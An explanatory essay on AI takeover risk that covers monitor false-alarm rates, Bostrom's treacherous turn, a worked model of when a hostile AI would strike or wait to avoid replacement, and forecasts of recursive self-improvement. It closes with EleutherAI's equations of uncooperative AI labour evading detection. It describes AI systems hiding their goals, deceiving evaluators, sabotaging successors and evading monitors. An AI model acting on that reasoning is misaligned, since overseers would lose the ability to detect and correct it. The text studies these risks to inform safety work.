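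A made-up example shows why better monitoring of AI systems wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose one system in 1,000 is plotting against its makers, and a monitor raises the alarm for 90% of plotting systems and 5% of harmless ones. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each real plot. An engineer who had investigated 40 alarms and found nothing would have reason to hurry through the next. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more plots.

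An AI system might produce noise on purpose, or learn which behaviour sets off the alarm. But military history gives some reason for hope. Japan lost the war it began at Pearl Harbor, and Israel recovered within weeks from the surprise attack of 1973. A surprise usually gives the attacker a temporary advantage, which the victim can overcome if enough of its strength survives. An AI takeover would need a surprise that also prevented people from recovering.

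### The treacherous turn

Such a surprise could come at what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*, the point in his account of a takeover when the AI system stops preparing in secret and acts openly. Until then it cooperates with people, because they would shut it down or retrain it if it didn't.

The idea undermines the most natural way to check that an AI system is safe, which is to watch it in a controlled setting and release it if it behaves well. A system with friendly goals would behave well there, and so would a hostile one that understood its position. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is hostile. If both kinds of system would certainly pass, the chance is still 20% however many tests it passes.

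Bostrom imagined that years of experience with AI could make prediction worse. Early driverless cars and military drones might cause accidents, and each more intelligent generation might cause fewer. People would reasonably conclude that more intelligence means more safety. That pattern would hold until a system became intelligent enough to have a reason to hide its goals.

A treacherous turn doesn't always require deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the best way to do that is to behave as the sponsor wants. Later the system becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and does so. Its goal never changes, and even a perfect lie detector would have found no deceit before the system discovered the new method.

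The deceitful version has an obvious weakness, because it requires a system to hide its goals well from the start. AI systems improve in stages, so one that is good at hiding should come after others that were bad at it, and people might catch those. Some systems have already hidden cheating from their evaluators and been caught. Whether catching them protects people depends on how developers respond. If developers just train a system until they no longer catch it deceiving them, they may get an honest system or one that is better at deceiving them.

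### Strike now or wait

An AI system also takes a risk by waiting, because its makers may replace it. A simple illustrative calculation shows how this risk could affect whether it waits.

Suppose that a hostile AI system would succeed with probability p if it tried to take over now, and with probability q if it waited until it was stronger. While it waits, there is a probability d that its makers replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals. It can try only once and cares only about success. Its chance of success if it waits is (1 − d)q, so it waits if

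(1 − d)q > p

Let p be 0.1 and q be 0.6. If d is 0.3, waiting gives the system a chance of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, compared with 10% if it acts now, so it waits. If d is 0.9, waiting gives it a chance of 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, so it acts now. The two options give equal chances when d is 1 − p/q, or about 0.83.

If the system acts early, it fails nine times out of ten. The failed attempt would probably serve as a warning, provided people recognised it and it did limited damage. If the system waits, people see only good behaviour, although a takeover is more than four times as likely.

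Frequent replacement would also make good behaviour more informative. If every hostile system acted early, a system that had behaved well for a long time would probably not be hostile, but researchers could learn nothing from the same record if hostile systems preferred to wait.

The result depends on several assumptions that may be false. If the replacement shared the old system's goals, the old system would lose little by being replaced and could leave the attempt to its successor. The system might also misjudge p, and an overconfident one would act too soon.

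A real system could also choose not to attack at all. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1 and never attempting one, which would mean permitted work followed by retirement, at 0.2. When d is 0.9, never attempting a takeover is better than attacking now (0.1) or waiting to attack (0.06), so the system has no reason to attack. When d is 0.3, waiting to attack is worth 0.42, so never attempting a takeover is no longer the best option.

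### Could anything count against "it will find a way"?

Critics complain that nobody can refute these arguments. If an engineer explains how a safeguard would stop an AI system, someone can always reply that a more intelligent system would find a way round it. If the engineer adds another safeguard, someone can give the same reply.

The complaint is fair when people use the phrase to end a discussion, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's original claim about chess, which he called a "testable, falsifiable prediction". If Kasparov kept losing to Mr. G, the belief that Kasparov was better would be wrong. The odds games are a better example, because people disagreed about them in advance. Titotal's victories counted against the idea that a much stronger player will win from any position, and Leela's later results against the idea that a missing queen decides the game.

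Someone who believes that an AI system would find a way past its safeguards could make the claim testable by stating the system's goal, the safeguards, the resources on each side, the time allowed and the expected success rate. For example, they might predict that a particular system will get past particular safeguards in at least half of 100 attempts. Three successes would clearly refute that prediction, though a stronger system might still get past the same safeguards.

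Results from several generations of AI would be more informative. If each generation were much more capable than the last but did no better against the same safeguards, that would be evidence against the claim that intelligence can always find another route. It would also be evidence against the claim if people and AI systems searched for a long time and found fewer and fewer new ways past the safeguards, and later systems found none that they had missed. The same is true if weaker AI systems with more resources could reliably contain stronger ones without needing an ever larger advantage. If very capable systems turned out not to pursue goals for long, the comparison with a chess player would no longer apply. The claim would become more believable if each generation kept defeating safeguards that experts had expected to hold.

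The possibility of a treacherous turn makes such tests harder to interpret, because a system that was waiting for a better opportunity might fail on purpose. Believers could then dismiss every failure as a trick, which would make their claim unfalsifiable. Researchers can reduce this problem by rewarding systems for breaking the safeguards, so that the systems have a reason to try. Leela, for example, has no reason to lose at chess on purpose. Researchers would also have to agree beforehand which failures to accept as genuine.

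No safe experiment can test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity or people would find a way to stop it, so the evidence for either claim will always come from smaller contests. Those who think people would stop it should be able to say how many broken safeguards would change their minds.

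## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve

People would have less time to test each generation of AI if AI systems began to design their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because better AI speeds up research but each discovery tends to make the next one harder, and either effect could be stronger.

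### Does each doubling come sooner?

The simplest model covers only software and holds computing power fixed. S stands for software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets out of the same chips, and C for all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

S = C^r

The exponent r, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times efficiency S doubles when research C doubles once. At r = 2, doubling research doubles efficiency twice, while at r = 0.5, research has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

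If AI systems do all the research, then doubling the software's efficiency means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research done each month is therefore proportional to the software's efficiency, S.

To double S, the researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r). C starts from a higher level each time, so every doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. There are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

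2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

Suppose that a company has done 100 units of research when AI takes over the work. At r = 1, the first doubling takes another 100 units and the second another 200. The workforce also doubles after the first doubling, so both take equally long. At r = 0.7, the first doubling takes 169 units and the second 455. The second doubling takes longer because it requires 2.7 times as much work from a workforce that has only doubled.

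The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.6 years | About 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About a month | About 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 11 days | About 13 months |

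Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. They could take less than two years or more than a decade, depending on a fairly small difference in r.

When r is above 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is 27.5 months at r = 1.2. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding at some point. It matters whether AI has far surpassed people by then.

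Nobody knows whether r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, and their estimates fell on both sides of 1. They also had poor data on research effort and software improvement. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

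In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more researchers, which gives some reason to doubt that AI progress will be explosive. But better AI software, unlike better wheat, could do the work of additional AI researchers.

### What could slow it down

The formula assumes that AI researchers need chips only to think, but they also need them to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. If a thousand AI researchers had to share the chips that a hundred people used before, most of the AI researchers would spend their time waiting. Better ideas might make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

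Some discoveries also help only when a company trains a very large model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods, T is the computing power for training, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it any further does nothing. Past discoveries do seem to have helped the largest models most. One possible reason is that companies expected to keep buying chips, so they had little incentive to look for methods that work without them.

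Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up work. If a ten-hour job includes one hour that only a person can do, automating the other nine makes the job at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. AI progress might therefore come in spurts, speeding up while AI improved the parts it was good at, then stalling until it could help with the rest.

Physical limits are easy to calculate for some parts of the software. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The limit for AI as a whole is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), partly by asking people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a comment on the paper, one of the two accepted that their range was far too narrow. A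 wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more probable, because the limit might be much higher than they had assumed.

### From one equation to a forecast

Davidson's 2023 takeoff report used a more elaborate model. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much *effective compute* (training computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to do each one. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, so AI becomes able to do the next tasks sooner. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive work to being able to do 100%.

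With Davidson's preferred settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and software have both improved faster than he expected, and putting newer data into the same equations moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, estimates the required computing power in a similar way but models the whole economy. In the model, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their models are a good guide to what happens once AI does all AI research.

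Davidson and Houlden's paper covers that later period. Their analysis starts when AI can do all AI research, which comes after automated coding. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would probably compress more than three years of progress at recent rates, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, models AI progress in three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In the third, AI improves without human researchers until it becomes superintelligent. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at nearly every mental task, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

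They focus on research taste because automated programmers would soon be short of chips for experiments. A company that can't run more experiments can still gain by choosing better ones. With median settings, each doubling of the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In the simple formula, an r of about 0.79 gives the same ratio, though the two models measure different things. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

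Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used this model to estimate a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 43% chance that it would within three years. He then raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips or automates the wider economy.

A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project lowered its model's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff by accounting for the time needed for training. A discovery about how to train AI is of little use until someone trains a new AI system with it. Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, thought there might be other delays that nobody had included, so he set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

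### How strong is the feedback now?

Many people call AI that helps to improve AI *recursive self-improvement*, but they mean quite different things by it. Some count any feedback, while others require AI to do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom point out this ambiguity in a note for METR (2026), therefore ask whether there is *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added any more people or chips. They don't forecast a date.

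Its condition is a product of three numbers:

(returns to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better software) > 1

The simple model in effect sets the second and third numbers so that they multiply to 1, which leaves r on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the first number, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on the relationship between training computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Progress is therefore self-sustaining if the second number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index makes research more than about 15% more productive.

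Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

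The engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure even lower. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, and the feedback would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, but the METR note calls their calculation very loose.

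*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and improvements to AI build on themselves if each round of them leads to a bigger round. If each round were only a tenth bigger than the last, self-sustaining progress could begin several rounds before anyone noticed an acceleration. People could also mistake very fast progress for self-sustaining progress when it comes only from companies buying more chips.

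The models answer different questions, and only one gives a time from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Model | What drives progress | Main result | Automated coding to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI does more research tasks as effective compute grows | Median of about three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive work | Not stated |
| Forethought (2025) | AI does all software research | Feedback could overcome diminishing returns | Not stated |
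| GATE (2025) | AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips | Human-level AI in 2034 | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Automated coding, then better research taste | Dates for each stage | Under one year: 30%; under three years: 60% (Lifland) |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Several feedback loops between AI, research and the economy | Feedback probably too weak so far to sustain itself | Not stated |

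Lifland's 60% owes a good deal to his own judgement, since the model alone gave 43%.

### What goes into the forecasts

In its 2025 model, the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would automate coding from the trend in METR's *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In its first paper on the subject, in 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months.

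Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that the faster pace might not last. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, and that spending couldn't keep growing so quickly once it made up most of the cost of training. His version of the model also gave very different dates for automated coding depending on how horizons grew. If they grew faster than exponentially, the date was 2029. With steady exponential growth it was 2034, or 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months.

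Time horizons may soon stop being useful for settling such disagreements. To measure a horizon of a month, METR has to write month-long tasks and pay skilled people to do them, and the cost rises with every doubling. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when people most needed to know whether progress was speeding up. No one knows which horizon would amount to automated coding either, and it could be anywhere from a month to many years.

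The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2, expects uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and thinks coding would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

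That answer is only as reliable as the starting figure. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the current uplift were 1.04, the same calculation would give almost four years.

The AI Futures Project also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates for automated coding. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same few people chose the settings each time, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

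### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

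Neither figure measures how fast research is going. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code doesn't necessarily have eight times as many good ideas. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and AI does 80% of that instantly. They save 40% of their time, so their work goes about 1.7 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if they had to check the code or wait for chips to run their experiments.

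In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. People are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity, and Anthropic's engineers may have more reason than most to be enthusiastic about Claude.

Research decisions are closer to what the AI Futures Project calls taste. When Anthropic compared its AI systems' decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A researcher who makes better choices gets more out of the same chips, so better decisions by AI would matter more than another rise in the share of code it writes.

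Spending on AI research assistants has also grown quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which daily AI spending by the company's median researcher rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find AI worth using, but it doesn't measure what the spending produces, which could be a breakthrough or many failed experiments.

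A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun measures results more directly. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. They had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours or $2,500 worth of human work. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

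The easiest improvements were already gone when AI models began contributing to AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches soon runs out of apples to pick, and adding more of the same robots won't help much, though a taller one would. Finding out whether AI research is becoming self-sustaining would require testing whether each generation of AI can reach improvements that the last one couldn't.

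The evidence is consistent with AI saving researchers a lot of time, but not yet with self-sustaining AI progress. The METR note says that none of the arguments for a slowdown is overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### The day the population was due to become infinite

An equation can fit the past very well and still be wrong about the future. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years:

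N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The date was also von Foerster's birthday.

The curve comes from the same kind of feedback as in the simple model of AI. More people meant more inventions and better ways of producing food, which supported a larger population, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before.

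The forecast was at first too low. It gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. For 2000 it was too high, at 6.9 billion compared with just over 6 billion, and for 2020 it was far too high, at almost 27 billion compared with 7.8 billion. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

The curve failed because people began to have fewer children. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year, so by 1975 the forecast was already bound to fail, even though the total population was ahead of it. The growth rate showed the problem much earlier than the total did.

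Similarly, AI scores could keep rising for years after the feedback behind them starts to weaken. This is one reason to estimate the strength of the feedback, as Cunningham and colleagues do, rather than extrapolate from past scores.

But von Foerster's mistake doesn't show that AI will slow down in time to be harmless. The population grew to less than three times its 1960 level before his curve became useless. In the simple model with r = 1.2, software would already be about 1,000 times as efficient more than eight months before the equation reaches infinity, so the model could be badly wrong about the final months and still be right about the dangerous growth before them.

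### Why faster AI need not mean a faster loss of control

All of these models concern what AI can do, but people lose control only when AI gains influence over what happens. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that gaining this influence will take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital or power company that wants to rely on AI will also have to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators. Even if an AI system designed a new drug in a day, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see its effects.

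*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by Scott Alexander and other *AI 2027* writers, argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, and many workers started using one without waiting for their employers' approval. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work of adoption, from rewriting old software to training staff.

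How much this disagreement matters depends on the route to disempowerment. If people lose influence gradually as institutions hand their work to AI, the speed of adoption largely sets the pace, and slow adoption would give people years to respond. A takeover that begins inside an AI company needs much less adoption. The company is usually the first to use its own AI systems, gives them valuable computers to work with, and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or power stations to buy the systems.

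Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. These are the skills it needs for AI research, so AI could speed up its own development while remaining mediocre at most other jobs. The company with the best system could then gain a large lead over its rivals and governments.

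In a joint essay in November 2025, the two sides of the argument about normal technology agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

Rapid progress also leaves less time for safeguards. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. In the simple model, ten doublings take 19 months at r = 1.2. Lawmakers who began on the first day and worked at the EU's pace would still be debating their law at that point, and the AI in use would be far more capable than the AI they had set out to regulate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it.

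Politics can also slow AI down. Local opposition in the United States helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and fewer data centres would mean fewer chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves such obstacles out of its forecasts, which assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so the forecasts may prove wrong if a government responds to them by slowing development.

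## Simulations of a struggle for control

The growth models leave out anyone who might notice a problem and respond. Simulations include both sides of the struggle, so they can show how people might lose control even while trying to keep it. Some simulations are sets of equations, and others are tabletop exercises in which people play presidents and company heads dealing with a crisis.

### Two workforces

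The research group EleutherAI published the most complete set of equations in *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026). David Johnston, who did most of the work, set out to model who controls the building of the next generation of AI when people and AI systems share the job.

Some of the AI work is *cooperative*, meaning it helps people oversee and correct future systems. The rest is *uncooperative*, meaning it makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to produce systems that also do uncooperative work. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so an AI system that sabotages one task in 20 contributes to both kinds of work.

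When AI systems help build their successors, both harmful work and work that counters it can lead to more of the same kind. Suppose an AI system prepares training data for its successor and includes examples that reward hiding mistakes. The successor hides its own mistakes and prepares similar data for the next system. Another AI system might write a test that catches those examples, and its successor might write better tests.

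The two pools differ in two ways. People and cooperative AI systems sometimes produce uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*, and they also try to suppress such work. Uncooperative systems don't produce cooperative work by accident, and nothing suppresses it.

The human workforce stays the same size while AI labour grows. EleutherAI estimates that AI now speeds up AI development by about 20%, so AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour. If it doubles every five months, the two are equal after about a year. At that point, called *parity*, AI development is twice as fast as it would be with people alone. If Kokotajlo's estimate that AI already doubles the speed of coding applied to all AI research, parity would already have been reached.

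The equations measure time by the growth of AI labour instead of in months. A fast takeoff therefore follows the same path as a slow one in less time, and any calendar date depends on AI labour doubling every five months.

### The equations

Let q_c and q_u be the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1, and let q_h be human labour divided by AI labour. The amount of new work that would be uncooperative if nobody intervened is

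G = k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u

The first two terms are leakage from cooperative AI systems and from people. The third is *self-propagation*, in which the uncooperative pool reproduces itself. If k_uu is 1, it does so as effectively as the cooperative pool does.

Developers intercept a fraction O_fix of this work, and the rest gets through:

F_u = (1 − O_fix) G

New cooperative work is

F_c = (1 − k_cu) q_c + (1 − k_hu) q_h + (1 − δ) O_fix G

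The first two terms are what cooperative AI systems and people produce as intended. The third is intercepted work that developers put to good use. δ is the fraction of intercepted work that is wasted. Retraining a misbehaving AI system saves most of its labour, while blocking its output wastes it.

If F is the total of F_c and F_u, the shares change as follows, where a prime means the change during one unit of the clock (the time in which AI labour grows about 2.7 times):

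q_u′ = γ (F_u/F − q_u)

q_h′ = −q_h

The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new work at a speed γ, which depends on how often new AI systems replace old ones. In the second equation, human labour matters less as AI labour grows.

How much developers can intercept depends on a second contest, between detection and evasion. Let b be the known problems that developers have not yet fixed, s the ones they have fixed, and e everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight. The fractions of misbehaviour that developers can observe and intercept are

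O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

and the three stocks change according to

b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = F_e/F − e

Here ρ is the rate at which developers fix known problems. The final term in each equation is there because old knowledge covers a smaller part of a growing AI workforce. The inputs are

F_m = c_m (q_c + q_h/a_H)

F_e = c_0 F + a_E c_m q_u

F_m is new detection work by cooperative AI systems and people. Its productivity is c_m, and a_H measures how good AI is at this work compared with people. F_e has two parts. The first, with the constant c_0, is the difficulty of checking increasingly complicated systems, even if none of them hides anything. The second is deliberate evasion, and a_E is its advantage over detection. The model includes the rate at which evasion grows, but not the methods used.

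At the starting values, there are five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour, and the uncooperative share is 5%. Leakage is 0.37 units and self-propagation adds 0.05, for a total (G) of 0.42. Developers intercept 28% of that, leaving about 0.30 units. This is 5% of the 5.9 units of new work, so the uncooperative share does not change.

Now suppose that AI labour has grown so much that human labour hardly counts, with everything else unchanged. Leakage falls to 0.06, but self-propagation stays at 0.05. About 0.08 of 0.98 units get through, or 8%, and the uncooperative share starts to rise. It rises because too little human labour is left to dilute the uncooperative pool's influence, even though no AI system has become more hostile.

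### Where the numbers come from

AI systems gathered most of the evidence for the settings, and people made the final choices.

| Setting | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's records of deception in ordinary use, and Google DeepMind's sabotage tests |
| Fraction observed (O_obs) | 50% | Experiments with AI monitors, and data on how often companies detect hackers |
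| True uncooperative share (q_u) | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Leakage (k_cu and k_hu) | 0.062 | The value that would produce today's 5% share |
| Self-propagation (k_uu) | 1 | An assumption that neither pool has an advantage |
| Evasion advantage (a_E) | 2 | A guess that a system that could be caught tries harder than its monitors |
| Fix rate (ρ) | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour in Anthropic's AI systems halves about every four months |
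| Intercepted work wasted (δ) | 0.7 | A rough estimate that hardly affects the results |

The rate of observed misbehaviour is the best-supported estimate, although DeepMind's figure fell to a fraction of a percent when the tests became more realistic. The fraction of intercepted work that is wasted has the least support, but it hardly affects the results. There is also little evidence on self-propagation. Hardly any of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself, but EleutherAI treats all of it as if it did, because it expects self-propagation to become more common. This assumption greatly affects the results. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

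### A quarter of the workforce

With the central settings, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI calls anything above 10% high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The model also becomes less reliable above 10%, because a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one instead of just evading it, and companies that saw so much misbehaviour might stop expanding and spend the money on safety.

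The balance at 25% is fragile, because raising self-propagation by only 3–4% leads to a complete takeover. With the central settings, an uncooperative pool that had reached half of all AI labour would produce about 49% of new work, so its share would shrink very slowly. If self-propagation were 4% higher, the pool would produce slightly more than half of new work, and its share would keep growing.

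The share would fall below 10% if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative work were about 30% worse at reproducing itself, if developers put three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known problems six times as fast. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves a share of about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. If the initial share is lower or people make fewer mistakes, the final share is still the same, because AI systems eventually do nearly all the work.

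To account for uncertainty, EleutherAI also ran the model many times, drawing seven of the settings at random from plausible ranges. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% over the long term. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter crossed it within about five months of parity, and the fastest tenth at around parity. The slowest quarter took more than three years.

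The central path is slower than most of these failures. It crosses 10% about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to cross 20%. So the same equations, with settings that their makers consider plausible, give timescales from months to many years.

### No decisive day

In this model, nothing special happens at parity or at any other point. The uncooperative share depends on leakage, self-propagation, detection and fixing, which all operate long before parity and long after it. People often imagine instead that everything depends on whether AI systems are trustworthy on the day they take charge of building their successors. In the model, developers who reached parity with well-behaved AI systems could still lose control later if detection fell behind.

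This smoothness comes partly from EleutherAI's assumption that leakage is constant, since constant rates produce smooth curves. *AI 2027* has a sharp break, when Agent-4 turns out to have aims that Agent-3 lacked. When EleutherAI imitates this break by suddenly raising leakage to 0.9, cooperative systems accidentally turn nine-tenths of their effort into uncooperative work, and the uncooperative pool soon takes over almost completely.

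The sudden failure is easier to see than the slow one. New uncooperative systems need time to work on evasion, so the existing monitors catch many of them at first, and observed misbehaviour rises steeply before it falls again. In a slow failure, evasion can grow along with the misbehaviour, so developers may see no such peak and have less reason to think they need to act, even though they have more time. The peak depends on the new systems misbehaving straight away, so an AI system that waited for a good opportunity, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn, might not produce one.

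### Good paths with bad twins

Developers observe only the true uncooperative share multiplied by the fraction they catch. They would observe 2.5% whether they caught half of a 5% share or a tenth of a 25% share. For every good path in the sample, there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a clean record can't prove that AI development is safe.

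However, two percentage points is a large gap when the observed rate is only 2.5%. Some of these twins might look different under precise measurement, but today's measurements are far from precise.

By the point of parity, a third of the sampled bad paths did not resemble any good path, differing from every one by more than one percentage point. The amount of misbehaviour observed can therefore be convincing evidence that a path is bad, but never that it is good.

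Even a crude check of whether observed misbehaviour is higher than it is today helps predict how a sampled path will end. Before any evidence is seen, the chance that a path ends well is 35%. At parity, when AI labour equals human labour, that chance rises to 60% if misbehaviour is no higher than today and falls to 29% if it is higher. When AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding chances are 79% and 22%. The percentages at parity imply that only about one path in five would show misbehaviour no higher than today's at that point.

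### An early warning system

Johnston hopes a better version of the model could become part of an early warning system for loss of control. The main missing number is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers catch, which he suggests measuring by testing old AI systems with new audits.

Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of an AI system's tasks at release. A year later, a better audit of the same system on the same kinds of task finds 4%, and later ones find 4.8%, 5% and 5%. Once the results level off, researchers can conclude that the true figure was about 5% and the first audit caught half of the misbehaviour. This only works if companies keep their old AI systems, audits and records of the tasks.

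The answer comes late, perhaps too late if AI is improving quickly. EleutherAI suggests that companies could use older, better-understood AI systems to build new ones, even when they have more capable systems.

Anthropic's published audits offer some support for the model. When the company retests an AI system with a newer audit, the misbehaviour score tends to rise, as predicted. But Anthropic also changed the AI judges that score the audits, so stricter judges could explain the rise. One reader similarly pointed out that a growing number of detections means little unless researchers also track false alarms, which the model assumes never happen. Scores for older systems have not levelled off either, so researchers cannot yet use them to work out the true rate of misbehaviour.

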